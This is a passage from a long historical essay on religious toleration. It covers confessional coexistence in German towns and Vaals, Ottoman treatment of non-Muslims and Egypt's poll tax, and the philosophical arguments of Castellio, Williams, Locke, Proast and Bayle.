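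Baptismal records also suggest that the divide existed before parity, which more likely preserved it than created it. Caesmann (2026) studied 4.9 million names from 2,210 German towns and found that Catholics and Protestants chose nearly the same names for decades after the Reformation began in 1517. Their choices diverged sharply from 1580 and had settled into a stable pattern by 1618, thirty years before parity. Caesmann links the split to the founding of Jesuit and Protestant colleges, so teachers and clergy probably had more to do with it than the division of offices.

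It is harder to tell whether parity made people less hostile. Catholic preachers in Augsburg gave regular sermons against Protestant doctrine. From 1650, Lutherans held a Peace Festival every August 8, the anniversary of the day in 1629 when they lost their right to worship. François thought that these rituals let people act out the conflict under strict control, which made real violence less likely. But the rituals could also have kept old grievances alive, and his evidence does not rule this out. Parity clearly did remove the largest prize from the conflict, control of the city government, because neither side could win it by driving out or outnumbering the other.

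### A baptism at Vaals

Rival confessions competed for the children of mixed marriages, whom they could not split evenly. Kaplan's book *Cunegonde's Kidnapping* reconstructs what happened in 1762 when a couple in Vaals had a son. The mother, Sarah, was a Dutch Calvinist, and the father, Hendrik, was a Catholic from Aachen's territory.

The Catholic priest agreed to marry Hendrik and Sarah only after they promised to raise all their children as Catholics, but Hendrik privately gave Sarah a written promise that the children would all be Calvinists. On the Privacy Studies Podcast, Kaplan counts four conflicting agreements in all, and the Times Higher Education reviewer of *Cunegonde's Kidnapping* doubts that anyone can now know what the couple agreed to. Many mixed couples raised boys in their father's religion and girls in their mother's, though no church approved of this. That custom would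 have made Hendrik and Sarah's son a Catholic.

Sarah's family got the baby to the Reformed church first. As they held him over the basin, Hendrik's sister Cunegonde ran in and tried to carry him off to the Catholic priest. Jacob describes her as simple-minded in *Walking the Terrain of History with a Faulty Map*. The Protestants pulled the baby away from her, and the authorities arrested her.

About thirty young Catholics then crossed the border at night with clubs and a pistol and freed Cunegonde from the tavern where guards were holding her. The Dutch government considered this worse than the kidnapping, because an armed band had invaded its territory. It sent troops, pressed Aachen into handing Cunegonde back, and arrested the village priest, Father Bosten, as the supposed mastermind. In response, Catholics in Aachen attacked Protestants and killed one. The Dutch then closed every Catholic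 church they controlled in the region, which drew in the neighbouring Catholic princes.

The case against Bosten was weak. When guards first arrested her, Cunegonde said that the sexton's father had told her to take the child, and she blamed Bosten only in later testimony. A Dutch official had also promised some of the rescuers a pardon if they testified against Bosten. Kaplan trusts her first statement more but does not claim to be sure. The court convicted Bosten after five years and kept him in jail over a sum he could not pay, until the authorities relented.

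Doctrine did not require any of this, because each church accepted the other's baptisms as valid. Even the midwife, an illiterate Catholic who went to Mass every morning, told her critics that "baptism is baptism". But most people treated baptism as the moment when a child joined one community and was lost to the other. Kaplan found other cases in which relatives abducted children for this reason, most often after one parent had died and the surviving parent was free to raise them in the other faith.

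Richter argues that the congregations in Vaals lived together peacefully, that Catholic clergy did not preach hatred, and that the violence came from lower-class Catholics in Aachen. Kaplan thinks relations across the region were very bitter, partly because Aachen's Catholics still remembered the Protestant risings of 150 years before. The two accounts differ partly in the area they cover. Most of the Protestants who worshipped in Vaals lived in or near Aachen, so peace in the village helped them little if they could not travel there safely.

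### Trade and its limits

Clergy and moralists would have preferred less contact between the confessions. The Tablet's *Cunegonde's Kidnapping* (2015) recounts their advice that Catholics should use Catholic notaries and doctors, and that Protestants should do business and play cards with other Protestants. People constantly ignored this advice, and gained customers, servants and sometimes friends by doing so. A family with a maid or business partner of the other confession had something to lose from a riot.

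But living close together also gave people far more occasions for offence. A Lutheran prince could accept a treaty and then seldom see a Mass, while a Protestant in Aachen had to decide what to do every time a priest carried the Sacrament down the street. Every mixed marriage could also start a fight over the child's religion.

A minority that brought trade to a town could get permission to live there more easily than permission to worship there. In 1656 a fire destroyed about four fifths of Aachen's houses. The Dutch government offered to pay for rebuilding the entire city if the magistrates would allow Reformed worship. The magistrates refused at once, but continued to let Protestant merchants live and work in the city.

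## How did Ottoman rule keep religious communities at peace, and at what price?

The Ottoman sultans let Christians and Jews keep their worship, their clergy and their own marriage law if they paid a special tax and accepted a lower rank than Muslims. A person's religious rights depended on which community he belonged to, whereas under the German settlements they depended mainly on where he lived. In Salonica, a Greek could marry and divorce under one law and his Jewish neighbor under another, and both kept their own law if they moved to Damascus.

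A Muslim dynasty conquered Christian peoples and set the terms of the arrangement itself, rather than negotiating a treaty between equals. But until the early sixteenth century most of its subjects were Christians, so it had good reason to offer terms they could accept.

### Protection and submission

The terms came from a much older Islamic practice, the *dhimma*. *Christians and Jews in the Ottoman Empire* (Braude, 2014) describes it as a contract that let non-Muslims live under a Muslim ruler and practise their religion on stated conditions. In theory the offer was open to Jews, Christians and the Sabians, a group whose identity is uncertain, while polytheists had to convert or die. Muslim rulers who conquered huge Zoroastrian and Hindu populations could not carry out that threat, but they could stretch the category of Sabians to include these new subjects.

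Muslims had a religious reason for leaving Jews and Christians alone. They believed that Moses and Jesus had received the same revelation as Muhammad, but that careless followers had garbled it. A Muslim could therefore think a Christian badly wrong and still believe he had a damaged version of the truth. Toleration was also practical, because the first Muslim armies had conquered far more people than they could convert.

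The conditions touched most of daily life. Non-Muslims could repair their old churches and synagogues but needed a licence to build new ones, and no church or synagogue could be taller than a mosque. They could not ring church bells, parade in public or seek converts among Muslims, and they had to wear distinctive dress. A Muslim man could marry a Christian woman, but a Christian man could not marry a Muslim woman. Non-Muslims also paid higher customs duties and the *cizye*, a yearly poll tax on each adult man. Officials enforced these rules unevenly. Braude doubts that anyone can say which group was taxed more heavily overall, because rates varied so much from place to place.

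Several of these rules, like the plain fronts of the Dutch house churches, kept the minority's worship out of the majority's sight and hearing, which reduced its effect on devout Muslims. Dress codes and height limits were meant instead to make the ranking of the religions obvious to anyone walking through the town.

The dhimma also protected Christians from each other. Muslim rulers generally kept the churches as they had found them, so no Christian group could use the government to suppress its rivals. Braude credits this with preserving more varieties of Christianity in the Middle East than in most Christian countries. The effect was a little like the normative year's, though nobody had negotiated a date.

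Muslim dissenters had no such protection, because the dhimma covered only non-Muslims. Ottoman sultans killed or deported many of the Kizilbash, Muslims they suspected of loyalty to the Shiite rulers of Iran. Theodore Beza had made much the same distinction between heretics and outsiders.

The sultans also broke the contract when it suited them. From the late fourteenth century until the seventeenth, their officials took boys from Christian villages, mostly in the Balkans, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers and administrators. This levy was the forced conversion of children, even though some of the boys rose to govern the empire and a few families may have welcomed the chance.

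According to *Minorities* (2012), the empire was more tolerant of religious minorities than the Christian states of its time, but non-Muslims were second-class subjects. Many of the Jews whom Spain expelled in 1492 settled in the empire. A Jew in Salonica could not become the equal of a Muslim, but he could live openly as a Jew. In Spain he would have been expelled or killed for doing so.

### The story of 1453

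According to the traditional account, after Sultan Mehmed II took Constantinople in 1453, he appointed a monk known for opposing union with Rome as the new patriarch. Mehmed made him and his successors heads of all Orthodox Christians in the empire, with their own courts and the job of collecting their people's taxes. The Armenians and Jews then got similar terms. Scholars called the result the *millet* system, from a Turkish word that could mean a religion or a people.

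Braude and other historians refuted this account in the early 1980s, finding that later generations had projected nineteenth-century institutions back onto the fifteenth century. Until the 1830s, the government had no arrangement with Jewish clergy comparable to its dealings with the Christian patriarchs. Before the early nineteenth century, its officials only occasionally used "millet" for a non-Muslim community. Braude instead describes "a series of arrangements" that varied with time and place.

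Karen Barkey and George Gavrilis (2016), in *The Ottoman Millet System*, keep the old name but describe something similar, a set of ad hoc negotiations between the rulers and the heads of the communities. They argue that the Ottomans recognised that their subjects were too diverse to be made alike, and did not think they should be. Barkey stresses how this benefited the state. A bishop or rabbi who depended on the sultan for his position had good reason to keep his people quiet and help collect their taxes, and the sultan did not need to send an official who knew Greek marriage law to every village.

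Braude and Barkey disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Braude mainly disputes that there was a uniform system with a founding date, and Barkey does not claim there was one. But the lack of a founding charter did matter to the communities, because an Ottoman bishop had a document of appointment that the next sultan might not renew, whereas a German congregation could cite a clause in a treaty.

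Braude adds two reasons why the sultans worked through clergy. The church was often the only Christian institution that had survived the conquest. Orthodox clergy were also unlikely to help a Catholic invasion, because the two churches hated each other and Catholic crusaders had sacked Constantinople in 1204.

Ueno (2025), in *Burying the Millet System*, divides the bargain into three stages. Until the late seventeenth century, the Ottomans mostly wanted money from the Christian churches and cared little how strong the patriarchs were. Then Catholic missionaries began winning over Orthodox and Armenian Christians, and the government strengthened the patriarchs in Istanbul to stop the missionaries. From the mid-nineteenth century, the government saw the clergy themselves as a possible pretext for foreign intervention and tried to control them more tightly.

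The sultan held the clergy under him responsible for their people's conduct. When Greeks rebelled in 1821, Patriarch Gregory V condemned the revolt and excommunicated its leaders, but the sultan still had him hanged from the gate of the patriarchate on Easter Sunday.

### What could a Christian expect from a judge?

Communal courts dealt mainly with marriage, divorce and inheritance. Muslim judges heard criminal cases and any dispute between a Muslim and a non-Muslim. In *Judicial Biases in Ottoman Istanbul*, Kuran and Lustig (2012) used fifteen of these judges' registers, from two courts in the capital, dating from 1602 to 1697. They extracted 2,282 commercial trials from 10,080 entries and compared the verdicts by each side's religion.

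The rules favoured Muslims, because a Christian or Jew could not testify against a Muslim. In the 1,413 trials between two Muslims, the parties called 741 witnesses, all of them Muslims. Yet Christians who sued Muslims won more often than any other group in the table.

| Who sued whom | Trials | Share won by the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim sued Muslim | 1,413 | 59.0% |
| Muslim sued Christian | 224 | 57.6% |
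| Christian sued Christian | 377 | 59.4% |
| Christian sued Muslim | 96 | 71.9% |

Suppose a Muslim customer refuses to pay a Christian shopkeeper, and only Christians saw the sale. The shopkeeper cannot use them as witnesses, so he takes half the money and drops the matter. He sues only when he has Muslim witnesses or a good document. The cases that Christian shopkeepers brought to court were therefore unusually strong, which is why Kuran and Lustig do not conclude that the judges preferred Christians. The shopkeepers lost mainly through private settlements, which nobody recorded.

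The number of lawsuits fits this explanation. Istanbul was about 59 percent Muslim and 35 percent Christian. If people had dealt with each other at random and sued equally often, suits by Christians against Muslims and suits by Muslims against Christians would each have made up about 20 percent of trials. The actual shares were 4.3 percent for Christians suing Muslims and 10.1 percent for Muslims suing Christians. Both are low because people mostly did business within their own religion, but that does not explain why the first is less than half the second.

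Moneylending may explain some of the gap in lawsuits. About two thirds of the trials between Muslims and Christians concerned debts. The creditor was usually Muslim and was nearly always the one who sued, so Christians may have sued less partly because they had lent less. Kuran and Lustig found no statistically significant difference between the success rates of Christian and Muslim plaintiffs in the debt cases alone. It is still plausible that Christians held back weak cases, but the raw gap probably overstates how often they did.

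A written contract helped plaintiffs win. They won 84 percent of the time when only they produced a document and 60 percent when neither side did. Once Kuran and Lustig controlled for documents, the advantage of plaintiffs who sued Muslims was no longer statistically significant. But a document was of little use without witnesses to confirm it. Against a Muslim, those witnesses had to be Muslims, and a Christian might have to pay them.

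Favouritism in court could also hurt the people it favoured. *The Financial Power of the Powerless* (Economic History Society, 2018) summarises research by Kuran and Jared Rubin on loans in Ottoman Istanbul. Muslims, men and members of the elite paid more for credit than other borrowers because lenders knew that a biased court might help these groups avoid repaying.

The parties in the 377 trials between Christians could have gone to a church court instead. Kuran and Lustig suggest that Greeks and Armenians saw the Muslim judge as neutral between them. Some Christians also went to him for things their own church refused, such as a divorce. Braude thinks legal autonomy may not have made much practical difference, because so many non-Muslims took their cases outside their own courts, though few records of those courts survive for comparison.

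### The poll tax and conversion

Anyone who became a Muslim stopped paying the poll tax, so every poor Christian had a constant reason to convert, even if no official threatened him.

The economist Mohamed Saleh has measured the effect in Egypt, where nearly everyone was a Coptic Christian when the Arabs conquered the country in 641. The Ottomans took Egypt only in 1517, after most of the conversions to Islam had happened, so his results concern the tax itself, not Ottoman policy. From about 750 the law set the tax at one, two or four gold dinars a year for the poor, the middle group and the rich. Before 969, the tax was about 8 percent of a year's wages for a man in the lowest group and negligible for the rich.

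Saleh's evidence on payments is 408 individual tax records on papyrus, dating from 641 to 1100. He compared districts where people had paid more than average with those where they had paid less, using lists of churches and monasteries from about 1200 and 1500, and samples from the 1848 and 1868 censuses. He also allowed for earlier differences between districts, such as town size.

Villages in the high-tax districts were 15 percentage points less likely to have a Coptic church or monastery in 1200, and 38 points less likely in 1500. In the nineteenth century, people from those districts were still about 16 points less likely to be Copts. The Copts who remained were better off than their neighbours. In the two censuses, 33 percent of employed Coptic men had white-collar jobs, compared with 14 percent of Muslims, and the gap was wider where the early tax had been high. This would make sense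 if the tax had mostly driven out the poor.

The papyri cover only four of Egypt's 42 early administrative units. Local officials may also have set the tax partly in response to conversions, so Saleh used each district's distance from Arish, the border town the Arabs captured first, to predict how heavily it was taxed. He got similar results, but this method works only if distance affected conversion through the tax alone. Arab settlers were more likely to live closer to Arish, and people may have converted because of their Muslim neighbours as well as to save money. Persecution between 1250 and 1517 also reduced the number of Copts.

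Conversion was public and very hard to undo. Broadstreet's *Identity Taxation* says that converts in early Islamic Egypt had to declare their faith to the authorities, take an Arabic name and become the client of an Arab patron. The penalty for leaving Islam was death, and the children of a Muslim father were Muslims. A family might convert in one bad year to escape the tax, and its descendants could not go back when times improved. When conversion is this hard to reverse, small yearly pressures can add up to a large change in the population.

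### Free communities, unfree members

In his essay in Heyd's *Toleration* (1996), Will Kymlicka uses the Ottoman case to distinguish two kinds of religious toleration. One protects individuals' freedom to question, change or abandon their religion, and the other protects a group's freedom to run its own affairs and enforce its doctrine on its members. He calls the millet system "a federation of theocracies" because Muslims and Jews left each other alone but punished dissenters within their own communities.

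Kymlicka is arguing against the American philosopher John Rawls, who concluded from Europe's religious wars that governments should guarantee freedom of conscience. Kymlicka supports that freedom but denies that peace requires it. Rival religions have to tolerate each other to avoid war, but it is less obvious why any of them has to tolerate heretics among its own members. He thinks liberals need a separate argument for that, based on the value of being able to revise one's beliefs. Moshe Halbertal challenges that argument in his reply, *Autonomy, Toleration, and Group Rights*. He does not think freedom depends on being able to choose and revise one's deepest aims, and he worries that liberals who insist on this will force their ideal on people who do not share it.

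Kymlicka follows an older account of the history, in which three official communities governed themselves from 1456 until the First World War. Bishops had less power than this account suggests, since their people could often take disputes to the Muslim judge. But his distinction still holds, because members who broke with their religion could suffer badly.

In 1843 the authorities in Istanbul beheaded a young Armenian who had converted to Islam and then returned to Christianity. The British ambassador protested, and the next year the Ottoman government promised to prevent such executions.

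In 1846 the Armenian patriarch excommunicated Armenians who had become Protestants under the influence of American missionaries. Other Armenians turned them out of their shops and homes, and some bakers refused to sell them bread. They could not live without a church, because a subject needed a recognised community to vouch for him and register his marriage. With British help, they gained recognition as a separate community in 1847, but this did not help an Armenian who wanted to belong to no religion. Any division among communities faces this difficulty with people who want to leave.

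### Equality by decree

In February 1856, at the end of the Crimean War, the sultan issued the Reform Edict under pressure from Britain and France, his allies against Russia. The edict promised non-Muslims equal taxation and equal access to schools and government posts. Mixed courts would hear their commercial and criminal disputes with Muslims, and no one would be forced to change religion. The government also told the non-Muslim communities to reform their administration and give laymen a share in it. The Armenians adopted a constitution with an elected assembly in 1863.

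The reform that promised equal citizenship also made the communities more formal. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Millet System*, the reforms largely created the system people now imagine as medieval, because the government was trying for the first time to impose uniform rules on all its non-Muslim communities.

Few people were entirely pleased with the new equality. The Ottoman statesman Ahmed Cevdet recorded Muslims lamenting that they had lost the supremacy their ancestors won in war. He also reported that some Greeks, who had been content to rank below the Muslims, objected to being made equal to the Jews. Non-Muslims were now supposed to serve in the army, but most did not want to, and the government did not much want them either. It replaced the poll tax with a payment for exemption from service, so most Christian men kept paying under another name until 1909.

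Foreign governments made equality more suspect. France claimed to protect Catholics, Russia the Orthodox, and Britain the few Protestants and sometimes the Jews. According to Encyclopedia.com, protection was often the first step towards invasion and annexation. A Christian who appealed to a consul might get a fair hearing for the first time, but he also gave his Muslim neighbours a reason to see him as a foreign agent.

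Nationalists offered Christians states of their own. Tas, in *The myth of the Ottoman millet system*, blames nationalism for destroying the old practices. Church schools had kept the Greek, Bulgarian and Armenian languages alive, and they now taught national history in them. Bulgarians won a church separate from the Greek patriarch in 1870 and a state in 1878. Religious communities spread across an empire can live alongside each other, but nations usually want their own land, and people of several nations often lived in the same villages. As the empire lost territory, hundreds of thousands of Muslims fled or were driven from the new Balkan states, and many arrived in Anatolia with bitter memories of Christian rule.

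### The violence of 1860 and 1915

In the spring of 1860, fighting broke out on Mount Lebanon between Maronite Christians and Druze, whose faith grew out of Shiite Islam. The Druze won and massacred the people of several Christian towns. In July a Muslim mob in Damascus attacked the main Christian quarter and killed thousands, though estimates vary widely.

The pattern of the killing in Damascus is hard to explain by religious hatred alone. The rioters left the Jews largely unharmed. In the poorer suburb of Midan, Muslims protected their Christian neighbours. The rioters burned the quarter where some Christians had grown rich from European trade and consular protection, and Christians in the city had recently refused to pay the new exemption tax. The Algerian exile Abd al-Qadir, who had once led a Muslim war against the French, sheltered thousands of Christians. The Ottoman government afterwards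 executed the governor of Damascus for failing to stop the massacre.

In 1915 the government itself organised the killing. The empire was at war with Russia, and the ruling nationalist party, the Committee of Union and Progress, suspected the Armenians of siding with the enemy, as some did. It deported Armenians from most of Anatolia, including places far from any front. Soldiers, irregulars and local people massacred many of the deportees, and others died of hunger and disease on the way to the Syrian desert. Estimates of the dead run from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. Most historians call this a genocide, a term the Turkish government rejects.

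Under the dhimma, a Christian could always end his inferior status by converting to Islam. In 1915 conversion no longer reliably saved Armenians, because officials were trying to remove them as a people. That summer the interior ministry ordered officials to deport Armenians who had become Muslims too, although many women and children survived by being absorbed into Muslim households.

The older arrangement was partly responsible for the hostility. For centuries it had kept the communities apart in marriage and schooling, and Muslims had come to expect a higher rank under it, so equality felt like a defeat to them. It also left minorities with no defence of their own if the sultan turned against them. But while it was working, it produced nothing like the mass killing of Armenians in 1915, because a ruler who taxed Christians and governed them through their bishops lost revenue and order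 when they were killed. By 1915 the Ottoman leaders had come to see the Armenians as a threat to the state's survival, and the war had removed most of the restraints on them.

Foreign guarantees made matters worse because they were poorly enforced. In 1878 the European powers made the sultan promise reforms and security for the Armenians, and said they would supervise him. They did very little, even when massacres in the mid-1890s killed perhaps 100,000 Armenians or more. The promise made Armenians look like clients of the empire's enemies, but no foreign army came to enforce it, unlike in Silesia, where the Lutherans had Charles XII's army behind them.

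### Family law in Lebanon and Israel

The Ottoman Empire ended in 1922, but its division of family law by religion is still in use. Lebanon recognises eighteen religious communities, and their courts apply their own rules to marriage and divorce. Israel inherited a similar arrangement through the British, who governed Palestine after the Ottomans. Rabbinical courts there control marriage and divorce between Jews, and Muslims, Druze and the recognised Christian churches have their own religious courts.

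Neither Israel nor Lebanon offers ordinary civil marriage. A Jew and a Christian in Israel who want to marry, or a Lebanese couple who want to marry without clergy, commonly fly to Cyprus for a civil wedding, which the authorities at home will then register. Like the worshippers who walked to church at Vaals, these couples cross a border to do what they cannot do at home. But a Jewish couple who married in Cyprus must still generally go to a rabbinical court in Israel to divorce, and the husband can block the divorce by withholding his consent.

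## What arguments led people to tolerate what they condemned?

Most of the rulers who made these settlements accepted toleration because they could not win, and felt little need for a theory of it. The theory came mainly from writers who had suffered or fled persecution and wanted to show that even a ruler who could stop false worship ought to leave it alone. The hardest ruler to persuade would have been one who was certain that her church was right, strong enough to suppress the others, and convinced that their worship was sending people to hell.

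### Castellio on knowing who is a heretic

Sebastian Castellio published *Concerning Heretics* in 1554, a few months after Geneva burned Servetus. In the preface, signed with a false name, he wrote that he had looked into what a heretic was and found only that people use the word for those who disagree with them. He said a man who was orthodox in one city was a heretic in the next, so a traveller had to change his religion as often as his money. Aquinas had compared heretics to counterfeiters to argue against tolerating them. Castellio argued for toleration by comparing the beliefs all the churches shared to gold coins, the only money accepted everywhere.

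Castellio reasoned that Christians agree about murder and theft because those matters are clear, and that the Trinity, baptism and predestination must be obscure because Christians have argued about them for centuries. He argued that God would not make salvation depend on obscure questions, and that rulers should not kill people over them because the victims might be good Christians.

In the title of his reply, Theodore Beza called Castellio's party "new Academics", after the sceptics of Plato's old school. He thought that if the Bible was unclear about whether Christ was God, Christians had nothing left to defend. People also disagree about clear things, out of pride or laziness, so disagreement is weak evidence that something is unclear.

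Doubt also supports toleration less than it seems to. Suppose a ruler thinks it 60 percent likely that only her church saves people, and 40 percent likely that only the rival church does. If she forces a hundred members of the rival church to join hers, and they come to believe, the expected number saved rises from 40 to 60. She therefore has a reason to use force even though she is very unsure. Castellio thus needed his other premise, that God does not damn people over such questions, but a ruler who is certain of her doctrine will reject that premise as well as the appeal to doubt.

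Castellio was willing to let magistrates punish people who openly denied God, because they had no religion to tolerate.

### The politiques and the cost of war

In January 1562 Michel de L'Hôpital, the chancellor of France, told an assembly at Saint-Germain that it had met to decide how to hold the state together, not which religion was true. He said a man could be a citizen without being a Christian. That month the crown issued an edict letting Protestants worship outside the towns. Opponents later called people who reasoned like L'Hôpital *politiques*, meaning that they put politics before religion.

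The politiques made an argument for toleration that a devout Catholic could accept in full. They thought that a ruler's first duty was to preserve the state. They argued that France had too many Protestants to suppress without a civil war, which would do more harm than Protestant worship did. They concluded that the king should permit that worship, at least for now.

Jean Bodin, a lawyer who defended this position in his *Six Books of the Commonwealth* (1576), added that people who could not practise their own religion and disliked the official one might end up with none. He thought atheists worse than heretics, because people who did not fear God would not obey the law.

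Catholics who put souls before peace could answer, as Augustine had, that eternal fire is worse than any war. The politiques' argument also depended on toleration bringing peace, and the edict of 1562 did not bring it. That March, the Duke of Guise's men killed dozens of Protestants worshipping in a barn at Vassy, and the first of the French religious wars began.

Even when the politiques' calculation is correct, it supports toleration only while suppression would be very damaging, so a strong ruler can accept it and still persecute. By 1685 French Protestants had no army or fortresses, and Louis XIV could revoke their rights without risking a civil war.

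### Roger Williams and the city's business

After Massachusetts banished him in 1635, the Puritan minister Roger Williams founded Providence, in what became Rhode Island. In *The Bloudy Tenent of Persecution* (1644), he compared a church to a college of physicians or a company of merchants, whose members can quarrel, sue each other or even break up the company without disturbing the peace of the city. He cited ancient Ephesus, which was well ordered even though its people worshipped the goddess Diana.

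Williams concluded that governments exist to protect people's bodies and goods, which they can do whatever people worship, and that they have no authority over worship. He applied this to pagans, Jews, Muslims and "antichristian" worshippers, by which he meant Catholics.

Few people in this history fit the philosophers' definition of toleration as well as Williams, whose support for it did not come from doubt. He thought nearly every existing church was corrupt, and according to Governor John Winthrop, he eventually would take communion only with his wife. In 1672, when he was about seventy, he spent several days in public debate arguing against the Quakers' beliefs, while Rhode Island let Quakers live and worship there.

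The Boston minister John Cotton replied in 1647 that the foundations of Christianity were very clear. He argued that anyone who rejected them after repeated warnings was sinning against his own conscience, so punishing him did not violate his conscience. This argument lets the persecutor decide what his victim secretly believes.

A better reply was that worship affects the city's safety. If God sends plague and war to places that allow idolatry, as the legislators in Boston believed in 1675, then a Quaker meeting is as much the government's business as a fire hazard. Williams's boundary forbids a ruler to interfere with worship in order to save souls, but it still lets her interfere if she says she is protecting the neighbours.

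Williams set his own limit on toleration in a 1655 letter to Providence, where he imagined Catholics, Protestants, Jews and Muslims aboard one ship. The captain may not force anyone to attend the ship's prayers. But he commands the ship, and he may punish passengers who refuse to help defend it or who preach that there should be no captain because all are equal in Christ.

### Locke's *Letter* and Proast's answer

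In 1660 the English philosopher John Locke argued that a ruler could impose forms of worship for the sake of order, but by 1667 he had come to favor toleration. He wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (published in 1689) in late 1685, while in exile in the Dutch Republic, just after Louis XIV revoked the Edict of Nantes.

Vernon (2010), in *Locke on Toleration*, separates three arguments near the beginning of the *Letter*:

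- *Mandate.* Neither God nor the people has given rulers authority over souls, and nobody could sensibly hand over the choice of his own faith.
- *Belief.* Rulers have only outward force, and true religion is an inward conviction that force cannot produce.
- *Error.* Even if force worked, most rulers in the world have the wrong religion, so most people would be forced into error.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford chaplain, thought that these came to a single argument. Proast, in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider’d and Answer’d* (1690), set it out in five steps:

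1. There is only one true religion.
2. It saves only people who believe it.
3. Reason and argument produce belief, and force does not.
4. Force is therefore useless for saving souls.
5. Nobody therefore has a right to use force for that purpose.

Proast accepted the first three steps and denied the fourth. He wrote that force cannot replace arguments, but it can make people consider arguments they would otherwise ignore, and so help "indirectly and at a distance". In his view, most people get their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire. They then study only their own side's books and grow angry with anyone who questions them. He argued that gentle persuasion will not reach such people, so the ruler should lay "Thorns and Briars" in their way.

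Suppose a Baptist shoemaker has to pay a shilling for every Sunday he misses the parish church. The fine cannot make him believe in infant baptism, but it may make him ask whether his own opinion is worth a shilling a week, and after a few months he may go and hear the vicar. If the vicar convinces him, his new belief is as sincere as anyone's.

Proast rejected burning, maiming, prison and the loss of estates as cruel, and as self-defeating because spectators tend to admire people who suffer for their faith. He wanted penalties just heavy enough to make ordinary, reasonable people think, but declined to say how heavy that was.

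Proast argued that if moderate force is useful and necessary for saving souls, somebody must have a right to use it, because otherwise God would have left people without the means of salvation. Locke had said that states exist only to protect life, liberty, health and property. Proast replied that this assumed what Locke had to prove, because states exist for every benefit government can provide.

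### How Locke changed his ground

Locke answered in three more letters, the last unfinished when he died in 1704. Augustine had used Proast's idea against the Donatists, and Pierre Bayle had devoted a chapter to refuting it four years before Proast wrote, but Locke called it new. He barely defended his claim that force cannot lead to belief, and turned to other objections.

One argument was that fining dissenters was a poor way to make people think about religion. An Anglican who had never thought about it paid nothing, while a Baptist who had studied it for twenty years kept paying. If Proast really wanted people to think, he should have supported fining thoughtless Anglicans too. Proast replied that Anglicans did not need to think about their religion because they already held the right view. Vernon thinks this reply badly damaged Proast's case, which seems right. The fines also stopped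 as soon as a dissenter conformed, whatever he believed, and Locke observed in *A third letter for toleration* (1692) that nothing is easier than to profess a religion in words.

Careful thought does not reliably lead to the truth either. Locke told of the Reynolds brothers, two learned theologians, one Anglican and one Catholic, who argued until each converted the other. They still disagreed, so at least one of them must have ended up wrong.

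Locke also distinguished a state's ability to do something from its authority to do it. If ability alone gave authority, he wrote, there would be no difference between a church and a state, or between a family and the East India Company. He thought a surgeon needed the patient's consent to operate, whereas Proast thought competence and a state appointment were enough, even if the patient refused.

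Proast then asked why people setting up a state would leave out their most important interest, their salvation. Locke answered, as Vernon reconstructs it, that people can promise not to rob or kill each other and keep that promise, but nobody can promise to deliver his neighbour's salvation.

Locke's most important reply to Proast was that if rulers may use force for the true religion, each will use it for his own, as Louis XIV was already doing. Locke had written in the *Letter* that "everyone is orthodox to himself". Proast answered that his rule allowed force only for the religion that was actually true, and that God would punish rulers who misapplied it. He was still saying so fourteen years later in *A Second Letter to the Author of the Three Letters for Toleration* (1704), insisting that nobody could have a right to force people into any other religion.

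Locke objected that Proast kept assuming his own church was the right one, when that was the point in dispute. Proast thought it unfair that he could not assume this. But Locke was asking for a rule that Proast could justify to someone who did not already share his faith, not for Proast to doubt that faith. Vernon suspects that this idea of equality is the real basis of Locke's theory, though Locke never states it in the *Letter*.

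Locke would tolerate Jews, Muslims and pagans but not atheists, because he thought people who did not believe in God had no reason to keep promises and oaths. He also excluded people who would not teach toleration themselves, and churches whose members owed obedience to a foreign prince. His example was a Muslim who obeyed the mufti of Constantinople, but most readers have taken him to mean Catholics.

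### Does force fail to change belief?

In *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, the legal philosopher Waldron (1988) judged Locke's main argument "inadequate and unconvincing", for much the same reason as Proast. He based his objection on Locke's own theory of knowledge, which held that people cannot choose to see yellow as black but can choose what to look at. A government that controls which books people read and which sermons they hear can therefore change what they believe without forcing a belief on anyone.

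Some scholars think Waldron attacked the wrong argument. *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution* (Bou‐Habib 2003) takes Locke's main point to be that force cannot give people the right intentions. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* finds in Locke the more plausible claim that persecution generally fails because of how its victims react. Tate agrees that Locke gave up the argument from belief in his reply to Proast, but holds that Locke still had other arguments.

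History mostly supports Proast and Waldron's claim that force can change what people sincerely believe, at least over several generations. Bohemia was largely Protestant before 1620, but after a century of Habsburg pressure most of its people were Catholics by upbringing. Mohamed Saleh's figures on the Egyptian poll tax also support the claim. The tax was a fairly moderate penalty, yet the descendants of Copts who converted to avoid it were sincere Muslims.

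But Egypt is an awkward example for Proast, who thought Islam false. The tax worked for the religion in power, as Locke's reply about other rulers would lead us to expect. A strong ruler told that force cannot change minds can reasonably answer that it can change them if she starts with children.

### Bayle and the command to persecute

Persecutors since Augustine had relied on a parable in which a host tells his servant to fill the house by compelling people to come in. Pierre Bayle's *A Philosophical Commentary on These Words of the Gospel, Luke 14.23* (1686–88) argued that this could not be a command to use force. Bayle, a French Protestant refugee in Rotterdam, had personal reasons to write about persecution. The French authorities disliked a book he had published but could not reach him, so they imprisoned his brother Jacob, who died in his cell in November 1685.

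Solère (2016), in *The Coherence of Bayle’s Theory of Toleration*, sets out the central argument roughly as follows:

1. Suppose God ordered Christians to convert people by force.
2. The purpose of the order would be to protect and enlarge the true church.
3. Every church believes that it is the true church.
4. Every church would therefore persecute all the others, including the true one.
5. The order could therefore destroy the church it was meant to protect.

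Since God would not give such a self-defeating order, Bayle concluded, he did not give it.

He illustrated the point with Christian envoys at the court of a pagan emperor. The envoys admit that their religion will use force once it has the power, but say that only the true religion may do so. The emperor's minister accepts this principle but replies that the emperor's religion is the true one. The emperor then has every reason to suppress the Christians while they are weak.

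An obvious objection, which Proast made, is that God gave the order to spread the truth by force only to the true church, so heretics who follow it are usurping it. Bayle answered this objection with an example of two passers-by who each mistake an honest beggar for a cheat. One gives him money, although his conscience tells him it is a sin to encourage a cheat. The other sends him away with harsh words because he sincerely thinks this will reform him. Bayle judged the giver worse, because he did what he believed God had forbidden. On this view, a mistaken conscience binds a person as much as a correct one, so if God had ordered believers to spread the truth by fire and sword, even people who denied the Trinity would have been obliged to burn those who affirmed it.

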